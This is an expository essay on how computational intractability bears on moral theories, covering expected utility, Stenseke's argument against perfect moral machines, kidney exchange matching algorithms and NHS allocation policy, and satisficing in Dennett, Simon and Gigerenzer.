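Critics of utilitarianism argue that a moral theory is supposed to guide action and fails if it can't. Some utilitarians respond by turning to expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) tests this response on a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson.

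Dr. Jill is treating John. She knows that drug B will cure him with some unpleasant side effects, an outcome with a utility of 75. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely, worth 100, and the other will kill him, worth −100. Giving him nothing is worth −50. The best act is to prescribe the complete cure, but she can't tell whether that is A or C. If she thinks the two are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Drug B's is 75, so she should prescribe B, which seems sensible.

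Feldman argues that this works only because the example is simple. A real doctor in the United States could choose from at least 24,000 drugs. Pairs alone would give her about 288 million options, before counting different doses. For each option, she would have to list every possible outcome with its value and probability. If each pair had a thousand possible outcomes, she would need 576 billion numbers before she could calculate any expected utilities. Feldman concludes that expected utility is even harder to work out than actual utility, because it requires probabilities as well as values.

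J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, had conceded that people often have to rely on rough estimates, and sometimes on the toss of a coin. Feldman replies that if guessing is acceptable, people might as well guess which act will actually be best, and expected utility has no advantage. But it does have an advantage in Dr. Jill's case. She knows that B isn't the best drug, so if she guesses which one is, she will choose A or C and have an even chance of killing her patient. A rough estimate of expected utility will lead her to choose B. Feldman is right that people who use expected utility still have to guess, but it affects which guesses are sensible.

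Feldman also denies that blame depends on whether a person maximizes expected utility. A drunken doctor who gives up on the calculation and hands over the first bottle in the drawer deserves blame, even if it happens to contain the drug with the highest expected utility. A careful doctor doesn't deserve blame for choosing the wrong drug because solar radiation made the calculator malfunction. Feldman thinks that what a person should do to avoid blame depends on the circumstances, and might be to ask an expert, follow conventional morality, or pick at random if little is at stake and time is short. Calculating expected utility makes sense only in unusual cases, such as when a doctor has a few treatments to compare and can look up their success rates.

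Holly Smith examines the dispute in *Making Morality Work* (2018). On what Smith calls the austere approach, a theory can be correct even if people can't use it. On the pragmatic approach, people should reject or change a theory they can't use. Smith favours a hybrid approach for people who are uncertain about the facts. It keeps the theory as an account of what makes acts right and adds simpler guides for making decisions.

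Intractability counts against a theory only on the pragmatic approach. It still matters on the hybrid approach, because someone has to choose the guides, and a guide that required an exhaustive search would be no easier to use than the theory. Even on the pragmatic approach, how much it counts depends on who is supposed to use the theory and for what. A theory that can't help a doctor at a bedside may still help a committee with a year, a computer and a few treatment policies to compare.

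### What a perfect moral machine would have to do

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and recommends that developers aim for the best a machine can do with limited resources. This conclusion depends on several premises besides the hardness results.

One assumption is that a perfect moral machine must always find the best act. Stenseke analyses exact solutions partly because moral theories, read strictly, prescribe them, and partly because they are easier to compare than approximate ones. But only a moral argument could show that a machine does wrong whenever it falls short of the best. Most people would say that someone who gives a tenth of their income to the second most effective charity in the world has done nothing wrong. If they are right, an act can be permissible without being optimal, and a machine could always act permissibly without ever finding the best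 plan.

In the journal version of the article, Stenseke responds to this objection that anyone who sets a lower threshold for permissibility has to justify it, but does not attempt to do so. This is fair, but a threshold set at the best act needs a justification too. In a footnote to the preprint, Stenseke allows for a justified threshold of permissibility in place of an optimum.

Lowering the threshold doesn't always make the problem easier. Deciding whether any plan is worth at least *k* can be as hard as finding the best plan when *k* is close to the maximum. It is easy when *k* is low enough for a single good action to reach it. Stenseke also points out that approximate answers can be intractable. For example, estimating probabilities to within a set margin in a large network of uncertain causes is NP-hard.

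Calling it impossible to find the best plan in a finite list also requires stating a time limit, because exhaustive search would eventually find it. Stenseke includes some undecidable problems, which more time wouldn't solve. One is planning over an unlimited future when the machine can observe only part of its surroundings. A machine can avoid this problem by giving its plans an end date. Others come from logic, such as telling whether any given set of general rules is consistent, and a machine could run into those without planning far ahead.

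For the NP-hard problems, Stenseke's argument also holds only if P ≠ NP and no new kind of computer can solve them quickly. The journal version gets the second condition wrong, saying that perfect moral machines are impossible if P ≠ NP and the extended Church–Turing thesis is false. That thesis is that no physical device is faster than an ordinary computer by more than a polynomial amount. For the argument to work, the thesis must be true, or at least any exceptions must be of no use for NP-hard problems. Otherwise, some unusual device might solve those problems quickly.

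The hardness results concern worst cases, which a particular machine might never encounter. A machine that only chose among four flood-relief actions could be perfect by consequentialist standards if someone gave it the right values. Stenseke accepts that the results may have limited relevance to many real systems, such as self-driving cars, whose abilities and tasks are much more specific.

If these premises are true and brains are no better than computers at NP-hard problems, morally perfect people are impossible too. Whether people fail morally when they fall short of the best act depends on the dispute about "ought" and "can". On Howard-Snyder's view, an agent has no duty to perform an act it can't reliably find, so a machine that did the best it could find might be doing everything it ought to do. On Carlson's and Andrić's view, it would almost always fail in its duties, though often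 blamelessly.

### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which is partly about how people think and partly about what moral theories may demand. According to the preprint, "moral behavior, moral problem-solving, and moral cognition" are "constrained by computational tractability", "given some reasonable model of human moral cognition". Stenseke explains in a footnote that "reasonable" is deliberately vague because researchers don't agree on what kind of computer the brain resembles. Tractable problems here include those solvable in polynomial time and those whose difficulty grows explosively only with some feature of the input, as long as that feature stays small.

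As a claim about psychology, the thesis extends the idea from cognitive science that a model of human thought is inadequate if it requires people to solve intractable problems. For example, it would count against a model in which people choose among thirty interacting good deeds by finding the best of a billion combinations, because people choose within minutes and couldn't do so by that method. Used this way, the thesis assumes that moral thinking is a kind of computation, and Stenseke accepts that people who see human beings as mainly cultural, social or spiritual may find it irrelevant. The psychological claim concerns how people reach their moral judgments, whether or not those judgments are correct, so it doesn't require permissible acts to be optimal.

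Stenseke also uses the thesis as a standard for moral theories. A theory meant to guide people may need revising if it poses problems they can't solve with the resources they have. Followers of Bales can accept this standard and keep their criterion of rightness, because the standard applies only to theories meant to guide people. A critic would need Smith's pragmatic approach, or something close to it, to turn the standard into an objection to utilitarianism.

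This standard is also in tension with the claim that perfect moral machines are impossible. The claim depends on demands that machines can't meet, but the standard suggests revising such demands. A machine could then be perfect by meeting those that remain. Stenseke can hold both views by using the original theory to define perfection and the revised one to guide action, but that relies on Bales's distinction.

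Stenseke hopes the standard will help exclude self-effacing theories, which people would satisfy better if they didn't try to follow them. The usual example is act utilitarianism, because people who constantly tried to maximize the good might do less good than people with ordinary habits and loyalties. But a theory can be self-effacing without being hard to compute. For example, someone whose only rule is to fall asleep as soon as possible has nothing to calculate, but trying to follow the rule may keep them awake.

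Another suggestion is that some way of deciding produces the most moral value an agent can achieve with its limited resources. If the agent can store only finitely many programs, and there is an agreed way to score each one over the situations the agent will face, then at least one program must have the highest score. But that doesn't mean anyone can find it. The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of memory, so the search for the best program can explode just as the search for the best plan does.

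Stenseke also thinks the thesis can help settle whether someone who acted badly is to blame. Lacking the time, memory or knowledge to work out what to do may excuse them, but it is fair to hold them responsible if they had everything they needed. An NP-hardness result can't decide this by itself, because it describes how difficulty grows over a whole family of problems, and blame concerns one case. A council that chose a disastrous plan from a list of four actions couldn't excuse itself by saying that planning is NP-hard, but one with thirty actions and one hour might have a good excuse, unless it had known about the flood for a week and spent the time on something else.

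## Matching kidney donors to patients

Kidney exchange programmes regularly solve an NP-hard problem to decide which patients get transplants. Someone with kidney failure may have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but can't, because their blood groups are incompatible or the patient has antibodies that would attack the organ. If two patients in this position could each use the other's donor, the pairs can swap donors. In a longer exchange, each donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and the last donor gives to the first patient. According to *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil*, such programmes arranged a fifth of adult living-donor kidney transplants in the United States in 2021.

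### A swap or a cycle of three

Suppose a hospital has three pairs, A, B and C. A's donor suits B's patient, B's donor suits the patients in both A and C, and C's donor suits A's patient. If the hospital arranges the first swap it notices, between A and B, two patients get kidneys and C's patient stays on dialysis. If A's donor gives to B's patient, B's donor to C's patient and C's donor to A's patient, all three get kidneys.

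Each donor gives only one kidney, so choosing one cycle rules out every other cycle that includes any of the same pairs. With three pairs there are only two cycles to compare, but a pool of 5,000 pairs can contain more than 400 million cycles of two or three pairs. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) reports that figure, proves the main hardness result, and presents the first method that could handle a national pool.

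Programmes keep cycles short because the operations should happen at the same time. Nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ, so a donor could back out once their own patient had received a kidney. Abraham and colleagues estimate that a three-way cycle needs 9 to 18 doctors, about 12 nurses and almost six operating rooms. A short cycle also affects fewer people if it falls through, which can happen when last-minute tests show that a donor and patient are incompatible.

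### Why a limit of three makes the problem hard

If only two-way swaps are possible, finding the largest number of them is tractable. Suppose P and Q plan to swap, and R and S have no one to swap with. If R could swap with P, and S with Q, then replacing the first swap with these gives two swaps instead of one. Whenever a set of swaps isn't the largest possible, a chain of changes like this can add another. Jack Edmonds published a method in 1965 that finds such a chain in polynomial time, so a programme can keep improving its plan until no chain is left.

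The problem is also tractable if cycles can be any length. The programme then only has to assign a different kidney to each patient. A patient assigned their own donor's kidney gets no transplant. Any such assignment splits into cycles, because every patient whose donor gives a kidney also gets one. The task is like assigning workers to jobs, which computers can do quickly even for long lists.

Under a limit of three, the software can no longer treat each transplant separately, because whether one is allowed depends on the rest of its cycle. Abraham and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for this limit and any higher fixed limit. Their proof starts from a known NP-complete problem. An example of that problem is deciding whether a hospital with ten surgeons, ten anaesthetists and ten nurses can form ten separate teams from a list of trios who are willing to work together.

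Abraham and colleagues turn each person into a pair in a kidney exchange. For each trio, they add three stand-ins, one for each member, and two helpers for each stand-in. These additions are needed because if each trio's members were linked directly in a three-way cycle, links from three different trios could form a cycle for a team that isn't on the list. The two helpers can form a three-way cycle with either the real person or the stand-in. If the hospital uses the trio, the helpers join the real people, and the three stand-ins form a cycle of their own. If it doesn't, the helpers join the stand-ins, and the real people stay free for other trios. Everyone in this artificial exchange can get a kidney exactly when the hospital can form its ten teams.

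The two easy problems are still useful, because the answer to the hard one must lie between theirs. Abraham and colleagues solved both for simulated pools based on data about the US population. These are the average numbers of transplants over ten pools of each size:

| Pairs in the pool | Two-way swaps only | Cycles of any length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 535 | 561 |
| 5,000 | 2,530 | 2,590 |
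| 10,000 | 5,470 | 5,590 |

A programme that allowed only swaps would therefore lose about 2 per cent of the possible transplants in a pool of 10,000, compared with about a quarter in a pool of 100. Abraham and colleagues also report that a limit of three almost always allows as many transplants as no limit.

### Finding the best plan without listing every cycle

Abraham and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer program, a standard form in which software chooses whole numbers to maximize a total within stated limits. Each cycle gets a 1 if the programme uses it and a 0 if not, the total is the number of transplants, and no pair may be in more than one chosen cycle. The full integer program for a large pool would use up a computer's memory before the search began, so their software starts with a small selection of cycles and adds others only if they might help.

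To find unlisted cycles that might help, the software gives each pair a score. It keeps the total of all the scores as low as possible, while making sure that the scores in each listed cycle add up to at least the number of transplants in that cycle. If the list for A, B and C contains only the swap between A and B, the scores could be 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The software then looks for an unlisted cycle with more transplants than its members' combined score. The three-way cycle has 3 transplants and a combined score of 2, so the software adds it to the list.

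The new prices are 1 for each pair, and now no missing cycle is worth more than the sum of its members' prices. Since a plan can use each pair only once, no plan can be worth more than the sum of all the prices, which is 3. The three-way cycle reaches that total, so it is the best plan. The same proof works for a pool with hundreds of millions of cycles, and the software doesn't need to store them all. It still has to search for missing cycles, but it can abandon a partial cycle as soon as the prices show that finishing it wouldn't help.

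Sometimes only a plan that uses fractions of cycles, such as half of one and half of another, can reach the highest total. Nobody can carry out half a cycle, so the software picks one of these cycles and considers two cases, one with it and one without. Each case may split again, so at worst the number of cases grows exponentially. In realistic pools with cycles limited to three pairs, Abraham and colleagues rarely found a difference between the best total with fractions and the best without, and their software rarely had to go back and try the other case.

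The software also takes a short cut by solving the easier problem in which cycles can be any length. If a plan made of short cycles already gives as many transplants as that solution, the software can stop immediately. This let it solve pools of 10,000 pairs in about the time it would otherwise have needed for 6,000. It ran on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory, where a leading commercial program had run out of memory on every pool of 1,000. The Alliance for Paired Donation, a US exchange, adopted the software in December 2006 and used it every two weeks.

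### Worst cases and real pools

Those results are consistent with the hardness proof, because the artificial exchange with stand-ins and helpers is a worst case that human biology is unlikely to produce. Real compatibility depends largely on a few blood groups and on which antibodies each patient has.

*Small Representations of Big Kidney Exchange Graphs* (2016) shows that the problem becomes tractable if every pair belongs to one of a fixed number of types and the types determine who can give to whom. Blood groups alone would give 16 types, one for each combination of patient and donor group. There are then at most a few thousand kinds of two-way and three-way cycle, however many pairs join, and the programme only has to decide how many of each kind to use. The number of combinations to try grows polynomially with the number of pairs, but it is still far too large to be practical, so programmes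 would go on using integer programs.

Worst-case guarantees have also improved, but they are still far weaker than what programmes achieve in practice. *A Faster Deterministic Algorithm for Kidney Exchange via Representative Set* (Tian and Xiao, 2026) cuts the main factor in the worst-case number of steps from 14.34ᵗ to 6.855ᵗ, where *t* is the number of transplants. The British programme finds roughly seventy possible transplants each time it runs its software. At that size, the old factor was about 10⁸¹ and the new one is about 3 × 10⁵⁸, and no computer could finish a search that actually needed that many steps.

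Approximation would not have been an obvious alternative. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) notes that the problem is also hard to approximate, and that working exchanges use integer programs. Abraham and colleagues also had a moral reason to insist on an exact answer, because any shortfall could mean unnecessary deaths.

### What programmes achieve

Many programmes now start chains with altruistic donors, who offer a kidney without having a patient in mind. The altruistic donor gives to the first patient, whose own donor gives to the next patient, and so on. The operations don't have to be simultaneous, because each patient can receive a kidney before their donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the chain stops, but every patient whose donor has given a kidney has already received one. Roth (2026), in *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain,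 and the APKD's 20th anniversary*, credits the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation with the first such chain, begun in 2007. The largest US programme, the National Kidney Registry, is now much bigger than the exchanges of that time and reports that it arranged 1,744 transplants in 2024.

In Britain, 164 of the 874 adult living-donor transplants in the year to March 2025 came from paired exchange, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025). About 72 per cent of the transplants that the software identifies go ahead. Over four years, 57 per cent of the patients who were easiest to match got a transplant through the scheme, compared with only 3 of the 96 patients whose antibodies react to practically every donor.

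Better optimization can't help a patient if nobody in the pool has a suitable kidney, but a larger pool might. In the simulations, a hundred separate pools of 100 pairs would produce about 4,000 transplants from two-way swaps, while a single pool of 10,000 pairs would produce 5,470. Joining the pools would add more than ten times as many transplants as allowing longer cycles in the single pool. The obstacles to joining pools are mostly legal and organizational. EURO-KEP's *European Kidney Paired Exchange Programme* (2025) describes an EU-funded project to build a shared matching system and test exchanges between countries. Roth's *Kidney exchange in India at a national scale* (2026) reports growing agreement on expanding in stages from exchanges within cities to a national programme.

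### Choosing what to maximize

The software needs a definition of the best plan, and "the most transplants" is only one option. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) sets out the British rules, which rank several aims and use each one only to break ties left by the earlier ones. The first aim is to maximise the number of two-way exchanges, counting any three-way exchange that contains a two-way one. The second is to maximise the total number of transplants.

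In the original example, the cycle through A, B and C contains the swap between A and B. If C's transplant proved impossible, A and B could still swap. The cycle therefore ties with the simple swap on the first aim and wins on the second. But suppose B's donor didn't suit A, so that the cycle contained no swap, and a fourth pair, D, could swap with A. The rules would then choose the swap between A and D for two transplants, even though the cycle would give three.

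Reliability alone doesn't justify this choice. Suppose each transplant has an independent 90 per cent chance of proving possible, and one failure cancels the whole exchange. The three-way cycle would produce 3 × 0.9³ = 2.19 transplants on average, and the swap 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. The swap would produce more on average only if the chance for each transplant were below two-thirds. Defending the British order would require another reason, such as the difficulty of arranging surgery for three pairs, or evidence that such conflicts are rare.

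Waiting time and other personal factors are considered last. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier run they have taken part in, up to 50 for being hard to match, up to 15 for a good tissue match, and 3 if the donors are less than twenty years apart in age. A patient in their third run has at least 100 points, while a newcomer can have at most 68. The points only break ties between plans that are equal on everything else, so they never reduce the number of transplants.

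A programme could instead build such factors into the main total. If D's patient reacts to nearly every donor and may never get another chance, the programme might give that transplant extra weight. The transplant would have to count for more than B's and C's combined before the software chose D's swap over the three-way cycle. The integer program can handle either version, but somebody has to decide whether one very hard-to-match patient should take priority over two others.

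Counting years of healthy life would change the plan again. *Economic Evaluations of Kidney Paired Donation, ABO-Incompatible Kidney Transplantation, and Maintenance Dialysis* covers a Dutch analysis that measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Patients gained an average of 2.11 quality-adjusted life years when the plan maximized transplants, and 2.33 when it maximized those years instead.

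Even when everyone accepts the goal, several plans may achieve it equally well. If A could swap with either B or C, software that always kept the first optimal plan it found might choose B every time, just because B came earlier in the file. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) examines fairer ways to choose among tied solutions and tests them on kidney exchange, among other problems. One possibility is a lottery among the tied plans, which would make the choice fairer without reducing the number of transplants.

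### What priority for hard-to-match patients costs

Altruistic donors force programmes to choose between helping more people and helping those with the fewest chances of a transplant. In Britain, an altruistic donor can start a chain of two or three transplants, or give directly to a high-priority patient on the national waiting list, which leads to one transplant. High-priority patients are very hard to match or have waited a long time. Until 2026, they were always offered these kidneys first.

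NHS Blood and Transplant's *Offering of Non-Directed Altruistic Donors to Tier A Recipients* reports donations before and after the service changed how it classified patients in 2024. In 2023, 7 of 63 altruistic donors gave to high-priority patients, and altruistic donors and their chains helped 129 people. In 2025, 26 of 65 gave to high-priority patients, and the total number of people helped fell to 105.

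The other 39 donors in 2025 all entered the matching runs, and 24 of them started chains, which averaged 2.7 transplants each. If the 26 had entered too and done equally well, about 16 would have started chains, for about 27 more transplants. The true figure could be higher, because donors to high-priority patients were more likely to have blood group O, which suits the most patients. It could also be lower, because more chains would have competed for the same pairs.

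In return, kidneys went to people who were much less likely to find another. Between 2020 and 2025, the typical high-priority recipient would have reacted to 93 per cent of donors and had waited 1,826 days, compared with 2 per cent and 469 days for the typical patient at the start of a chain.

In January 2026 the service asked its kidney advisers to vote on whether to keep this priority, end it or apply it only in some runs. Under the policy in force since April, high-priority patients have priority before the January and July runs, but not before the April and October runs. The advisers will review this in February 2027. Software could have calculated the most transplants possible under each rule, but the advisers still had to decide how many transplants they would give up to keep the priority.

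### What a programme knows before it starts

Kidney exchange is an unusually well-organized moral problem. The possible actions are transplants between registered people, so a computer can generate every option from a database. Doctors have done tests that predict which kidneys will suit which patients. These predictions are often wrong in individual cases, as shown by the 28 per cent of planned British transplants that don't go ahead, but a programme can measure its failures and give risky exchanges less weight. People also broadly agree that a larger number of successful transplants is better, even when they disagree about priorities.

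Planning over time is harder. The best plan for January might use a donor who could have completed a larger exchange in April, with pairs who haven't registered yet. Abraham and colleagues left this problem for later work because their method finds the best plan only for people already in the pool. If a programme waits for a better plan, some patients might also die or become too ill for a transplant before the next run.

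## Choosing one applicant among thousands before a deadline

A large number of options can be a problem even when the options don't combine. In *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a philosophy department that has agreed to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising philosophy graduate student in the country. By the deadline it has 250,000 valid entries, each with a long dossier, writing samples and testimonials. Every candidate has a right to equal consideration, and the department is obliged to choose the best. But reading everything would stop it from teaching, and paying for enough extra readers would bankrupt the fellowship fund.

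In computational terms, this problem is among the easiest, because the department could look at each applicant once and remember the best so far, as in the simplest of Stenseke's problems. But a tractable problem can still be too much work for a particular agent to finish by a deadline. If each dossier took an hour, ten people each reading for 2,000 hours a year would need twelve and a half years, which is longer than the fellowship lasts.

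### The procedure the department settles on

Dennett reports that colleagues who hear about this case soon arrive at much the same solution. The department makes a first cut using a few easily checked criteria that have some connection with ability, such as average grades, the number of philosophy courses completed or the weight of the dossier. It then draws 50 or 100 finalists by lottery from the remaining applicants. A committee reads the finalists' dossiers carefully and votes on a winner.

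The first cut is worth making only if its tests are better than chance. Dennett thinks grades are probably a somewhat better guide than the weight of the dossier, and clearly better than the number of letters in the applicant's surname. If nobody can quickly think of a test they have some faith in, the department should go straight to the lottery.

As Dennett says, this procedure is very unlikely to find the best candidate. If the first cut leaves 50,000 people, including the best applicant, a lottery for 100 places gives that person one chance in 500 of reaching the committee. The procedure is much better at finding someone good. Even without a first cut, the best of 100 people picked at random from 250,000 would rank about 2,475th on average, just inside the top 1 per cent.

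Dennett expects that several of the rejected applicants could convince a jury that they were obviously better than the winner. A lottery also gives applicants an equal chance but not equal consideration, since the committee reads only a hundred of the dossiers it promised to consider. Dennett answers that the department might lose the lawsuit and still be right to feel that it could not have made a better decision at the time.

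### Whether every decision is like this

Dennett thinks all real decisions under time pressure have this form. There is more to consider than time allows, so people use crude rules to ignore most of it, leave part of the result to chance, try to improve whatever comes out, and then put up with doubts about whether they should have done it differently.

When the department meets to choose its procedure, for example, the members have more suggestions than they can discuss in two hours, so the chair ignores some. In the free-for-all that follows, a loud speaker may have more influence than one with a good point. The chair picks out a few main points, which the members debate before voting. Meanwhile, each member has too many thoughts to follow and has to block some out, perhaps including the most important. Dennett suggests that the same pattern continues below the level of conscious thought,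 and that even natural selection produced merely workable designs in much the same way.

This is an argument from analogy, and Dennett says that working it out properly would take experiments by psychologists. Kidney exchange seems to be a counterexample, because its software leaves nothing to chance and can prove that its plan is the best. But it can prove this only for pairs who have already registered, and only after advisers have voted on what to maximize. Herbert Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture describes the choice involved here, between looking for the best solution in a simplified world and looking for a satisfactory one in a more realistic world. He says neither approach is better in general.

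### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, invented the term "satisficing" for looking at options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. His earlier paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued against the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which action is best. A person who satisfices needs only a standard for what is good enough, which Simon called an aspiration level.

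Suppose one option in 100 is good enough and the agent draws options at random. It makes one draw, and 99 times out of 100 that draw fails and the agent has to start again. If *E* is the average number of draws it needs, then *E* = 1 + 0.99*E*, so *E* = 100. The total number of options doesn't appear in the calculation, so an agent choosing among a billion options needs no more draws on average than one choosing among ten thousand, as long as one in 100 is good enough in both cases.

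This average holds for any list with that proportion of good options, no matter how someone has ordered it, because the agent draws at random. But individual searches vary a lot. Half end within 69 draws, while about one in twenty takes more than 298.

The fellowship committee doesn't satisfice in this strict sense, because it picks the best of a fixed number of finalists. If it instead read dossiers in random order until it found someone in the top 2,500, it would still read about 100 on average, but the winner's average rank would be about 1,250th instead of 2,475th. The result is better because the committee stops early when it is lucky and keeps reading when it isn't. However, it would have to recognize a top applicant without seeing the rest of the pool, whereas with a fixed number of finalists it only has to compare them with one another.

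### When good enough is hard to find

Satisficing doesn't help when good options are very rare. Someone trying random ten-digit combinations on a safe would need ten billion attempts on average. In the flood example, four of the fifteen plans score at least 9, so a council drawing plans at random, without repeating any, would need 3.2 draws on average to find one of them. If it accepted only the plan that scores 14, it would need eight draws on average, which is not much better than checking all fifteen.

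Demanding standards can bring back the combinatorial explosion. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs explain in *Satisficing* (2022) that people may set a separate standard for each feature of an option, such as the price, size and location of a house. This suits ethics because an agent can require a plan to be honest, safe and fair without deciding how much added safety would justify a lie. But if half of all plans meet each standard, independently of the others, only one plan in 1,024 meets ten standards and about one in a billion meets thirty.

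An agent that finds no acceptable option can lower its standard. Simon notes that people's aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. Lowering the standard would make sense for the fellowship committee if it had read 300 dossiers without success, because it should then suspect that fewer than one in 100 applicants meets it. But some moral standards should not fall just because a search has been long. For example, a company that can't find a supplier without forced labour still may not use a supplier that has a small amount of it.

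The agent also has to recognize a good option. Suppose the committee accepts every top applicant but also wrongly accepts one in twenty of the others. Among 10,000 applicants, it would accept all 100 top applicants and 495 others, so the first person it accepted would have only about a one in six chance of being a top applicant. The problem is worse for the railway software in the earlier example, because many safe programs exist but no method can recognize every one of them.

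People who can't measure what they care about often measure something else. In the 1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which two public agencies ran together. The agencies' heads seemed to agree about the aims, but they kept arguing about how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. Neither could work out what an extra dollar for maintenance or supervision would achieve. Instead, one judged spending by whether it kept a green space in a crowded city, and the other by whether children could play there with adult help. The fellowship committee, looking for promise, might similarly end up choosing applicants by their grades.

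Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than sixty years of research on satisficing. They conclude that it typically does worse than optimizing when the agent knows the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Satisficing can do better when some of these are unknown or when the best option is too hard to compute.

### Mill's almanac

Dennett complains that philosophers have mostly ignored the problem of deciding in time. They work out what an ideal agent should do and treat people's forgetfulness and lack of time as practical complications. They then regard practical advice as a less interesting subject, which Dennett calls "What to Do Until the Doctor of Philosophy Arrives".

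John Stuart Mill had addressed the problem in 1861, in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*. Critics objected that people don't have time, before they act, to calculate how their actions will affect the general happiness. Mill replied that people had had the whole past of the human species to learn what effects actions tend to have. They know from experience that murder and theft cause misery, and don't need to work it out again whenever they feel tempted. He compared them to sailors, who use the tables astronomers have prepared in the Nautical Almanac instead of calculating the positions of the stars at sea. Mill thought people start out with most common questions of right and wrong already settled, and need to go back to the principle of utility only when their rules conflict.

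Dennett replies that astronomers agree on a theory and calculate their tables from it. No ethical theory is as widely accepted, and nobody has a practical way to calculate with one or has derived the rules of everyday morality from one. Dennett compares ethics to an imaginary weather bureau whose computers predict tomorrow's weather correctly but take a month to do it. The forecasters therefore look at the maps, apply their favourite sayings about red skies and aching joints, and take a vote, so they can't credit the computers for any good record they have.

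Dennett also doubts that anyone could calculate the effects of an action without an arbitrary cut-off. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Years later, it was still unclear whether the accident had been good or bad overall. A chess program can look a few moves past an exchange of pieces to see how the position settles, but in life the results are never final.

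Mill can answer part of this. A rule doesn't have to follow from a theory if people have tested it often enough. Sailors could learn which winds to trust long before anyone could explain them, and Mill's argument mainly appeals to experience of this kind. The argument works well for theft, whose victims soon notice, but it is much weaker for actions whose effects take decades to appear, because nobody can test a rule about them many times.

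The almanac's tables serve every sailor because the stars move the same way whatever a ship does and whoever is on board. But the right action can depend on many circumstances at once, so a complete moral handbook would be as unmanageable as a stored response for every possible situation. Mill's reply therefore works only if a few circumstances settle most cases, and someone still has to find out which ones.

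### How long to think about how long to think

The fellowship committee could try to calculate how many dossiers to read. It would keep reading as long as the likely improvement in the winner was worth another hour's work. But to estimate that improvement, it would need to know how much the applicants differ, which takes time to find out. It would then have to decide how long to spend on the estimate, how long to spend on that decision, and so on, in what philosophers call a regress.

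A regress doesn't always take forever. If the choice took an hour, deciding how long to spend on it took half an hour, and each further decision took half as long as the one before, the total could never exceed two hours. The difficulty arises when deciding how long to think is as hard as the original problem, which can happen with combinations of actions. An agent may have to find a better plan to know how much it would gain. Similarly, Simon argues that judging whether further search is worthwhile would require difficult estimates in a situation that is already too complex.

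Sometimes a quick calculation shows when to stop searching, as when the kidney exchange software finds a plan that reaches the upper limit set by an easier problem. Where no such limit is available, Simon proposes using a standard based on experience. A committee that has awarded many fellowships has a rough idea of what a good applicant looks like, and can stop when it finds one, without estimating the value of reading more applications. Simon adds that if people keep adjusting their standards, their choices might in the long run match those of someone who perfectly accounted for the time and effort of searching. This helps less with a decision that someone makes only once.

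Another way to avoid the regress is to deny that people must decide how to decide. They stop deliberating because they are tired, the meeting is over, or they have always done it this way. Someone can still ask afterwards whether they stopped too soon.

Dennett wants people to have a better reason to stop deliberating than tiredness, so he recommends what he calls conversation-stoppers, such as "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise." These have to sound like reasons, because thoughtful people would ask what justified a rule that simply banned further discussion. Dennett admits that nobody could defend conversation-stoppers against unlimited questioning, and that no rule should be permanently beyond question. He still recommends them because he thinks having rules works to some extent, while having none doesn't work at all.

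Too much thinking can also make things worse, as in a puzzle that Dennett takes from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone presses, those who didn't get nothing. The obvious choice is not to press, but each person may start to worry that someone else will be nervous, and then that everyone else has had the same worry.

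A small doubt is not enough to justify pressing. If the other nineteen decide independently, not pressing has the higher expected payoff unless each is more than about 11 per cent likely to press. But each person's doubt gives the others a reason to doubt more. Hofstadter thinks a group of easygoing people might do better than a group of brilliant logicians, and Dennett sees this as a reason to want some rules that people don't keep re-examining.

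But conversation-stoppers can also end discussions that ought to continue. Someone might say "But that would be to break a promise" as a reason to keep a lunch date rather than help an injured stranger. Solymosi, in *Three Tools for Moral First Aid*, objects that Dennett offers no adequate ideal for measuring moral success, and proposes the philosopher John Dewey's ideal of democracy. Dennett does warn against avoiding the issue by sliding from "this was the best we could come up with" to "this was the best possible".

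### Gigerenzer on moral satisficing

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, goes further than Dennett, arguing that shortcuts can give better results than calculation even when people can calculate. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of choosing the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement money equally among the alternatives. Later studies found that equal division beat the optimal method on several financial measures, even though the method used ten years of stock data. With fifty investments, the method would have needed about 500 years of data to do better. The calculation is easy, but errors in the estimated returns and risks do more damage than the crudeness of the equal split.

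Moral calculations also rely on uncertain estimates, so the same thing could happen to them. But investors can compare methods by how much money each one made, whereas people who disagree about morality may not agree on what to measure.

The same rule can also have quite different results in different settings. Suppose parents divide their time equally each day among the children at home, each child is born three years after the last, and each leaves at eighteen. Two children would get 10.5 years' worth of attention each. With three children, equal daily shares would add up to unequal totals. The oldest and youngest would get 8.5 years' worth each and the middle one only 7, because the middle child never has the parents to themselves.

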